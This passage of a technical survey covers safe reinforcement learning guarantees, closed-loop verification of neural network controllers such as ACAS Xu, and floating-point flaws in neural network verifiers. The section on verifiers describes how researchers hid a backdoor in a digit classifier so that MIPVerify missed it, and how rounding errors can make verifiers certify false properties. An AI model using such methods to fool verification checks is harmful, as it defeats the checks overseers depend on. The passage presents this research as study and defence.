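A weaker goal is for the agent to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this goal is dangerous. Their agent never restarts, and its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still available to it, with probability 1. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there.

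The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. One such event is the agent's destruction. It becomes inaccessible if, after some time, the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent in this position incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot with normal abilities always has some means of self-destruction.

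The proof is short:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan ten times and never again, although the opportunity keeps coming back.
2. Consider a second environment that matches the real one until the eleventh attempt, which brings maximal reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out.
3. In the second environment, the agent would miss that reward forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the definition.
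4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat every plan without end. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and this chance keeps falling towards zero.

The theorem gives no timescale, so the destruction could come long after anyone stops using the agent. It also requires the agent to perform well in every computable environment, including absurd ones where the eleventh attempt at something brings a huge reward. An agent that gives such environments little weight can stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action earns half a point per step, while a second action earns nothing until some unknown time and a full point per step afterwards, if it ever earns anything. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the second action will ever earn anything at 1 in 103, and another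 attempt is no longer worth the half point it would give up. The agent avoids endless risk by stopping, but it may miss a better option.

### Asking an adviser

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate any step to an adviser and watch what happens. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must take the best long-term action with probability greater than some small ε. An adviser that meets these conditions can still be quite bad at the task.

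The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It picks one at random, with probability proportional to how likely it currently seems, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent goes ahead, because the action cannot lead into a trap under any of them. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely. In the two-lever example, the adviser would pull a different lever under each hypothesis, so the agent delegates once, sees the adviser pull the left lever, and learns that it is safe.

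If the agent effectively plans n steps ahead, its regret grows at most in proportion to n^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most in proportion to n^(1/4). A horizon 16 times longer makes the regret bound 8 times larger and the delegation bound twice as large. A small risk remains because the agent might drop the true hypothesis. The theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. The regret bound also contains the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which exceeds 30,000 for 1,000 hypotheses.

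Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose a similar agent, Mentee, for general computable environments. It hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with traps, using a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee delegated about 7% of its steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

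Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the agent has no overall safety guarantee. It may still fall into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. A mentor could instead veto dangerous actions, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter doubt that this would always work. People avoid many dangerous actions only because those actions are complicated and unfamiliar, so they might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one.

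### Growing a safe region from data

Pulling one lever many times reveals nothing about the other unless the agent already knows that exactly one is lethal. Physical machines are usually more helpful, because similar actions in similar states tend to have similar effects. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used this to prove that an agent can learn how a machine moves without losing control of it. Their method needs:

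- a calibrated model, meaning that with high probability the true next state lies within the model's error bars for all states and actions at once
- Lipschitz constants that limit how sharply the machine's behaviour and the policy can change
- a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere
- an initial policy that reaches the goal from at least a small set of nearby states

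The method looks for a region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy keeps the machine inside the set and eventually brings it to the goal. If v falls at every step from every state where v is at most c, those states form such a region. The algorithm tries to prove this for as large a c as it can:

1. For each point on a grid of states, compute the highest value that v could have after one step, given the model's error bars.
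2. Accept the point if this value is below the current v by more than a fixed margin, which covers the states between grid points.
3. Choose the largest c for which every grid point with v ≤ c passes.
4. Among the actions that, according to the error bars, keep the machine inside this region, try the one whose effect is most uncertain.
5. Update the model and the policy, and start again.

Suppose the margin is 0.03. At a grid point where v is 0.50, the model predicts that v will become 0.40, give or take 0.06. The worst case is 0.46, which is below 0.47, so the point passes. Further out, where v is 0.80, the prediction is 0.72, give or take 0.10. The worst case is 0.82, so v might rise, and the point fails. If measurements inside the region later reduce that error to 0.03, the worst case becomes 0.75, which is below 0.77. The region can then grow to include the point, provided that all the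 points with lower v pass too.

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every region computed by an idealised version of the algorithm is a true region of attraction, and no experiment takes the machine outside it. They also proved that, after finitely many measurements, this version has explored everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that the policy had to balance upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back from large angles. The initial model assumed too low a mass and ignored friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. Over 50 measurements, the safe region grew and control improved, and the pendulum never fell. However, like the tests of SafeMDP, the experiment used narrower error bars than the theorem requires. The narrower bars are likely to contain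 the true value at any single state, but not necessarily at all states at once.

The grid prevents this method from scaling. With 100 points per variable, the pendulum's angle and speed need 10,000 grid points, but a quadrotor described by 12 variables needs 10^24. Wendl and colleagues add that the method relies on manually resetting the system at every time step.

### Simulating many possible machines

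Two methods published in 2026 avoid the grid by proving a weaker guarantee, that the expected cost of each episode stays within a budget. In the first, by Wendl and colleagues, a cautious policy takes over whenever the agent risks exceeding the budget. The agent plans its exploration in a learned simulation, where an episode ends when the cautious policy would take over. The agent then gets a pessimistic estimate of the reward that this policy would still collect, so it learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to gather useful data.

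Wendl and colleagues also proved that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the agent performs well during learning too. In simulation, the agent met the cost limit on all five tasks, although its cautious policy had been trained on a machine that moved differently. They then tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, its final reward averaged about twice that of the cautious policy, and it stayed within the cost limit throughout.

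To be sure of staying within the budget, an agent would have to check its policy against every machine that fits the data, but there are infinitely many. The second method, from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), checks the policy against a finite number of machines drawn at random from a Gaussian process. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost on each of these machines is below the budget by a fixed margin. If at least one of them is close enough to the real machine, the policy is safe on the real machine too.

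This can take an enormous number of candidates. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of matching the real motion of any one state variable closely enough. With two variables, the chance of matching both is 1 in 10,000, and it takes about 30,000 candidates for a 95% chance of at least one match. With six variables, it takes about 3 trillion. The match must also be very close. For a machine with four state variables, 100 steps per episode, costs of up to 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an initial policy that stays 5 below the budget, the theorem allows an error of less than 0.000025 in each variable.

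Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer candidates are enough in practice. Their agent stayed within the budget throughout training on two simulated tasks, while a version that checked only the average prediction exceeded it on both. They also tested the method on a race car, starting from recordings of real drives. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed safe, while the average-only version had higher costs. However, the car experiment used a few neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorem does not apply to it.

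Both theorems limit only the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the budget.

### Safety at every step

Murali and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for an easier problem. Their agent, like the one in SafeMDP, knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. It also needs a set of safe starting states and a Lipschitz constant. With high probability, every state the agent visits is safe.

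SafeMDP's Gaussian process slows down as data accumulates because update time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues instead estimate each state's safety by averaging nearby measurements, so each update takes constant time. Averaging introduces an error that more data cannot remove. With their Lipschitz constant of 0.08 and averaging radius of 1, the error bound never falls below 0.08.

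On a 40-by-40 map of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, the method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation. A method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds with one violation. The paper also reports that the new method certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as the Gaussian process method, but the map has only 1,600 cells, so that comparison can't be right.

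### Zero violations and their price

The clearest theoretical results are for constrained MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Earlier algorithms let both the regret and the total violation grow like √K over K episodes, so violations kept accumulating. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed how to avoid violations altogether, with high probability, if the agent starts out knowing a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost c0 is below the limit τ. The basic algorithm also requires c0, but Liu and colleagues show how to relax this requirement.

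The agent repeats this policy until it has enough data to show that the policy's cost is at most halfway between c0 and τ. From then on, it overestimates all rewards and costs, by more where it has less data, and runs the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most τ. Overestimating rewards encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions, while overestimating costs prevents it from trying them before it has enough data to keep the estimated cost within τ.

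The regret bound is, apart from constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with K:

- H³/(τ − c0) × √(S³·A·K)

Here H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a margin τ − c0 of 1, this bound guarantees an average loss of at most 1 point per episode only after about 4 billion episodes. Real learning is probably much faster, since such bounds are loose. Halving the margin doubles the bound, so the same guarantee takes four times as many episodes.

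Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves a lower bound on the regret of every safe algorithm and presents an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm starts with the given policy, which has margin d, and uses it to find a policy with margin at least ρ/2 without breaking the constraint, where ρ is the largest possible margin. Its regret over T episodes is about √T/ρ + 1/(d·ρ), compared with √T/d for an algorithm that relies on the original policy throughout. If d is 0.01, ρ is 0.5 and T is 10,000, that is 400 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A barely safe starting policy is therefore much less of a handicap than it seemed, if a safer one exists.

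If the agent knows c0 but no safe policy, Liu and colleagues can only guarantee that the total violation stays below a constant, however long learning lasts. In the small example above, this constant is about 400 million, again ignoring constant factors and logarithms. An episode can exceed the limit by at most 10, so the bound would allow 40 million of the worst possible episodes. Under this bound, an episode with a cost below the limit can also cancel out one above it.

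*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. Its method also keeps violations at zero when the agent knows a strictly safe policy but not how far that policy stays within the safety limit. When the agent knows neither, this method too can only bound the total violation by a constant. Other work constrains only the policy that the agent returns after learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which lets that policy break the constraint slightly, from strict feasibility, which allows no violation.

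### What each method needs in advance

| Method | Given in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | an adviser who never enters traps; a list containing the true hypothesis | low regret, few delegations |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | calibrated model, Lipschitz constants, Lyapunov function, locally safe policy | machine stays in the safe region |
| Wendl and colleagues | cautious policy, initial set of models, smoothness limits | expected cost within budget in every episode |
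| Vignola and colleagues | rough model with a limit on its error, under which some policy is safe | expected cost within budget in every episode |
| Murali and colleagues | effects of all actions, safe starting states, Lipschitz constant | every visited state is safe |
| Liu and colleagues | strictly safe policy and, in the basic version, its cost | expected cost within limit in every episode |

These guarantees hold with high probability, and only if the assumptions are true. The exceptions are Kosoy's bounds, which concern average regret and the number of delegations.

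A strictly safe policy is the easiest of these to test. Li and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could start with a rule-based controller that prioritizes avoiding collisions and keeps to strict speed limits. Engineers can run it and measure its average cost, but if the controller is unsafe, the harm happens during the test. If each episode costs between 0 and 10, 150 episodes are enough to show, using a standard statistical bound, that the true average is at most 1 above the measured one with 95% confidence. Reducing that error to 0.1 takes about 15,000 episodes.

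As with SafeOpt, measurements can refute a Lipschitz constant but never confirm it. In the Martian test, if neighbouring cells are one unit apart, the constant of 0.08 rules out a change in slope from 25 to 29 degrees between them. Physics can help justify a constant, since a motor's maximum force limits how quickly a robot speeds up. But a car that hits a tyre changes speed almost instantly, so the smoothness assumption is least reliable around collisions, which the agent most needs to predict.

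Calibration has a similar problem. Engineers can compare a model's error bars with new measurements only in states that the machine has safely visited, but the theorems also require the error bars to be right in states it has never reached. Vignola and colleagues need a limit on the rough model's error, and because that limit applies to the whole error function, no finite set of measurements can confirm it. An adviser's clean record, like a million passed tests, is little evidence about situations that the adviser has not yet faced.

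The last four methods in the table differ in whether they need resets. Murali and colleagues' agent explores in one continuous run, but it must know in advance how to get back from each state. The other three, by Liu, Vignola and Wendl and their respective colleagues, have guarantees that assume the system is reset after each episode. That is practical for a model race car, which someone can carry back to the start line, but not for a crashed helicopter. Both 2026 papers on the race car list learning without resets as an open problem.

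## Verifying a network inside the system it controls, from 2019

The 2017 proofs about ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each concern a single advisory. One of them rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. But a network could satisfy this rule while alternating each second between advising a hard left turn and a hard right turn, and the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move after each one.

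A verifier therefore has to analyse the network and the aircraft as a closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's position and the new position becomes the network's next input. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) called the earlier properties sanity checks and tried to prove that no near-collision can ever happen during an encounter.

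### Following every possible encounter

Parts of the ACAS X family were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open systems modelled on early versions. VerticalCAS uses 9 small networks to give the pilot advisories to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS uses 40 to give advisories to turn. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. A near-collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

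Their method is a form of reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can get into from any allowed start:

1. Divide the possible encounters into small boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network might give somewhere inside it.
3. Mark the cells in which an encounter can begin.
4. For each marked cell and each possible advisory, calculate the range of states that the aircraft could be in one second later.
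5. Mark every cell that overlaps this range, add the cells where a new intruder could appear, and go back to step 4.

If the program ever marks a near-collision cell, the proof fails. If a step leaves the set of reachable cells unchanged, every later step will too, so the aircraft stay safe forever.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS safe under their model of how aircraft fly. With VerticalCAS, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart in altitude when they lose horizontal separation, and the reachable set stops changing 29 seconds later. The proof for VerticalCAS needed 653,600 cells and 52.5 million verifier queries, which took 5.5 processor-hours. The proof for HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours.

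In the model, the intruder flies level and the pilot accelerates almost exactly as advised. Allowing the acceleration to vary by 5 ft/s² either way reduced the guaranteed separation to 101 feet, and at 6 ft/s² the proof failed. It also failed when the pilot could take three seconds to respond. If the pilot was still following earlier advice to climb when the network advised a descent, the aircraft could pass above the intruder, and the network would then reverse its advice. Forbidding a second reversal restored the proof.

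HorizontalCAS was more fragile. Its first proof required both aircraft to hold exact turn rates and failed when they deviated slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained networks that alert more often, and the proof for these held with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. The proof also failed when sensor error in the intruder's position could reach 5% of its distance, because in many cells the network could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn.

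The proof can fail even when the aircraft can't collide. The program treats any advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it, so it marks some states that the real system can't reach.

### How the error grows and how to limit it

A controller with two ReLUs is enough to show how such errors build up. Let x be the distance from a target, with a sign for the direction, and let the controller compute

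- u = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x)

This always equals −x/2. Each step adds u to x, so x halves every time. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of the target after ten steps.

Interval arithmetic instead bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds this range to the range of x, which gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the new x. The range grows by half at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten steps. It is too wide because the method combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the network outputs −0.5 when x = 1.

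Splitting the starting range helps because u varies less within each piece. For x between 0.9 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and −0.45, so the new x is at most 0.55. CROWN's straight-line bounds also help because they express u in terms of x. With a slope of ½ for the lower lines, they show that u is within 0.25 of −x/2, so the new x is within 0.25 of x/2.

| Method | Range of x after one step |
|---|---|
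| Exact | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Intervals | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Intervals, range split into 2 | −1 to 1 |
| Intervals, range split into 20 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| Straight lines | −0.75 to 0.75 |

As before, splitting works only when there are few variables, so tools also use better-shaped sets.

The shape of the set affects the error even without a network. If the motion turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. After eight such turns the square is back where it began, but a program that draws a new box around the last one after each turn ends up with a box 16 times as wide as the square. A zonotope can have slanted sides, so it turns with the square and adds no error. For nonlinear motion, several tools use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval.

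### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds. They modified the system to round the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before running a network. The program then has to run the network only once to find its output for a whole grid cell, whatever the network's size or type.

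They also reversed the direction of the search:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small pieces. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each piece and each possible last advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to the grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states where a network would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.

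If the search got back to the beginning of an encounter, the aircraft could collide in the system with rounding. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collided, they made the grid finer and searched again.

The first search found real collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. It assumed conditions that favored the system, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached from behind while the slower aircraft was already moving out of its path, and the system advised a turn that took the aircraft back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Those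 angles represent almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Random simulation would probably have missed the most surprising cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft started at different altitudes, and only about seven ended in a near-collision. In those, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

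Bak and Tran also used the method to prove, in about 32 minutes, that the system with rounding is safe when the aircraft fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That proof applies to a real aircraft only if its software also does the rounding. It also rules out near-collisions only at checks one second apart. Two aircraft at these speeds can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

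### The 2026 ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools that verify physical systems, and one of its categories covers systems with neural network controllers. It doesn't rank the tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) did on 12 benchmarks. These are the results of three of them on some of the tasks:

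| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Airplane | refuted, 7 s | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 2 s |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
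| Cart balancing a pole | smaller start set only | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown |

On ten of the benchmarks, at least one tool reached a definite verdict on every version tested. The exceptions were the cart and the spacecraft. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers ten seconds, so a tool must follow the loop for 500 steps. CORA completed this only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set of starting states.

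Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the spacecraft's nonlinear speed limit, which depends on its distance from the target. The tight margin may also matter, since the spacecraft is at 98% of its limit in the worst starting state. JuliaReach did find a proof when the range of starting speeds was halved.

In the navigation task, the training method made a large difference to how hard the controller was to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first controller and 25 for the second.

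Small changes in the model reversed some verdicts. In the benchmarks, a controller reads the state, holds its output for a fixed time and then reads again, but immrax treats the controller as reacting continuously. Under that assumption it refuted a specification for a single pendulum that the other three tools had proved. In a task based on VerticalCAS, the aircraft starts with a vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the specification for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and refuted it for one who always chooses the worst. (A violation there is not yet a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.)

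Five tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Four of them were tested again in 2026, and their verdicts hardly changed, though JuliaReach became much faster on several tasks. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons, far fewer than the largest networks that verifiers can handle in isolation.

### Certificates that a network learns

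Most reachability tools follow the loop for a limited time. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe how to remove the time limit by finding a Lyapunov or barrier function for the whole loop. Such a function turns a question about all future steps into a question about one step, which an ordinary verifier can answer. When the function is a neural network, researchers call it a neural certificate.

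A barrier certificate h has to meet two conditions at every state x in the region:

- if h(x) ≥ 0, then x breaks no safety rule
- if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(next state) ≥ 0

Together, these conditions make the states where h(x) ≥ 0 an invariant set that contains no unsafe state. For a Lyapunov certificate V, the main condition is that V must fall at every step from every state where V(x) ≤ c, for some level c, except the goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues checked this same condition on a grid.

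Nobody has to guess the right function, because a program can learn it:

1. Train the certificate network on sampled states until it meets the conditions there.
2. Ask a verifier for a state anywhere in the region that breaks a condition.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the training data, retrain and go back to step 2.
4. If the verifier proves that none exists, stop.

In the earlier example, the car can now approach the wall at up to 15 m/s, and its controller updates every 0.1 seconds and always brakes at 5 m/s². Training on slow speeds might produce h = distance − speed, with distance in metres and speed in metres per second. The verifier could then return the state where the distance is 12 m and the speed is 12 m/s, so h is 0. After 0.1 seconds, the distance is 10.825 m and the speed is 11.5 m/s, so h is −0.675, which breaks the second condition. After more rounds, training might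 produce h = distance − 3 × speed, which meets both conditions at every speed up to 15 m/s.

This certificate is valid but very cautious. At 15 m/s it requires 45 m, although the car can stop in 22.5 m. A network with several ReLUs can follow the true stopping distance more closely, but is harder to verify. The loop may never finish, since each round of training can create new violations elsewhere. If it does finish, the proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

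Two benchmarks in the main verification competition indicate the problem sizes reached. Ladner and colleagues describe one of them, Cersyve, as containing nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion, and has about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The input set is the entire bounded state space rather than a small ball around one input. Each task has two versions, one with the network from initial training and one with the network after further training.

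LSNC-ReLU, the drone benchmark with only 275 parameters, concerns a Lyapunov certificate. Its ring-shaped regions contain the states where V lies between two values. To avoid sines and cosines, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore show that the controller stabilises this imitation, and they don't cover any difference between it and a real drone.

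Fink and colleagues consider certificates attractive for continuous tasks at CERN, such as temperature control, but say that constructing valid ones for large nonlinear networks is an open problem.

### When the controller sees through a camera

An aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera receives an image instead of the few numbers that ACAS Xu uses. Verifying this control loop requires a description of every image the camera could produce at each position, in every kind of light and weather, which nobody can write down.

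Researchers have used an image generator as a substitute. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the competition, the generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. It produces an image that goes directly into the steering network. A verifier can treat the pair as one network with four inputs and about 203,000 parameters. The specification requires the steering output to stay within a stated margin of a simple linear formula. Once a verifier proves this, an analysis of the whole loop can use the formula and the margin in place of both networks.

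Such a proof covers only images the generator can produce. In LinearizeNN, the two numbers for the surroundings range from −0.8 to 0.8 and must together represent every change in the scene. If the generator never produces snow on the taxiway, the proof does not cover snow. The generator may also produce images that no camera would record, and these can make a proof fail.

The cGAN benchmark's specification can also hold when the images are wrong. The benchmark's generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the two distances to agree. Both networks come from the same training process, so they could share an error. If the generator draws vehicles too small when the requested distance is 20 metres, and the second network has learned to read that size as 20 metres, the two distances will still agree.

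Engineers can compare a generator's images with real photographs, but no sample can show that the generator covers everything the camera will see.

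## Errors in the verifiers themselves, from 2020

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still report a false specification as proved if its code has a bug or its rounding errors hide a counterexample. A deployed network can also violate a specification that a verifier has correctly proved for exact real numbers, because of rounding in the network's own computations.

### When the order of a sum matters

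Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps about 16, and the single precision that machine learning libraries use by default keeps about 7. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example in double precision:

- (10^20 + 2020) − 10^20 = 0
- (10^20 − 10^20) + 2020 = 2020

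Suppose a neuron adds 10^20, 2020 and −10^20, and the specification requires an output of at least 1000. The exact sum is 2020, so the specification holds in real arithmetic. It fails in a double-precision program that adds 10^20 and 2020 first, because neighbouring double-precision numbers near 10^20 are 16,384 apart. Adding 2020 therefore changes nothing, and the program outputs 0.

Ordinary networks don't contain such large numbers, but they add up thousands of small ones, in an order that depends on the software and the processor. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce. *TAO* (2025) notes that results can also vary within a deployed system, for example when its scheduler changes the order of operations.

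### Two attacks on verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for wrong verdicts from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Their search had three steps:

1. Dim an image until the verifier can only just prove local robustness. Dimming it by a further ten-millionth of its original brightness would make the proof fail.
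2. Use the verifier to find the input in the allowed ball that comes closest to changing the label.
3. Nudge that input's pixels at random, by at most 0.0000002 each time, until rounding errors in the real program change the label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, with five standard ways of computing a network's convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input that violated a specification MIPVerify had reported as proved. The Winograd method, which is fast but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82. Ordinary images would fail much less often, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the very edge of robustness, but an attacker can also choose images at that edge.

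CROWN's looser bounds could not prove robustness for any of the dimmed digits, so it made no false claims about them. Jia and Rinard then designed a network on which CROWN did fail. To save time, CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always on, which changes the rounding errors. The network's label depended on whether one neuron's output exceeded 0.0000001. CROWN reported that this neuron always output zero, but rounding errors pushed its output over the threshold in all five ways of computing the network.

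Zombori and colleagues made the error much larger. For about half of the allowed inputs, one neuron in their network adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2^54. The real program adds the 1 last and gets 1, which changes the label. If the solver inside MIPVerify adds the 1 earlier, it gets 0 and does not detect the change. The researchers tested 8,500 versions of the network with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and all three gave the wrong verdict every time.

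A weight of 2^54 is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers, with typical weights of about 6.5 or 2.1. All three solvers still missed the counterexamples in more than 92% of these networks.

They then used the trick to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. Whenever the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the network changed its answer to the next digit. MIPVerify reported adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images, the same figure Tjeng and colleagues had found for the original classifier. The true figure was 100%, because an attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.1 could always trigger the backdoor.

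Zombori and colleagues defended against the backdoor by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion, so that ω and −ω no longer cancelled. This disabled the backdoor about half the time. In a test where the backdoor survived, the verifier found it on 98.3% of the images, and the change did not affect the classifier's ordinary accuracy. They expected other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

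### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Nobody has to attack a verifier for rounding to cause trouble. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the specification on the machine where a tool had found them but not on the machine used for checking. They therefore scored the tools twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. These are the error counts in the regular track:

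| Tool | Errors with no tolerance | Errors with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and these contradicted another 433 "proved" verdicts. Most of those verdicts came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and is described by its developer as unsound. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, and the top four tools kept their ranks. Some of the extra errors may not be real, since a tolerance can make a true specification count as false.

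The organisers said they had not found this problem in previous competitions, but did not explain why. The likely reason is that earlier rounds allowed a tolerance, which would have hidden most of these disagreements.

As a compromise, Ladner and colleagues decided in 2026 that a tool would earn full points for a counterexample whose output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, but that such a counterexample couldn't be used to penalise another tool's proof. Under these rules, Vibecheck and PyRAT had no errors in the regular track, α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

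### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the Marabou team's verifier reported every specification in a vision transformer benchmark as proved, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks with counterexamples that they had planted themselves. For each chosen input, they picked a random point in the allowed ball and a random wrong label. They then trained the network with two aims:

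- give the planted point the wrong label, but only by a small margin
- give the right label to every nearby point that an attack finds

The margin has to be small because a confident mistake affects nearby outputs, which makes the mistake easier for an attack to find. The second aim also has to cover points from several recent rounds of training, since fixing one point can break another. After training, Zhou and colleagues ran a stronger attack and discarded every counterexample it found.

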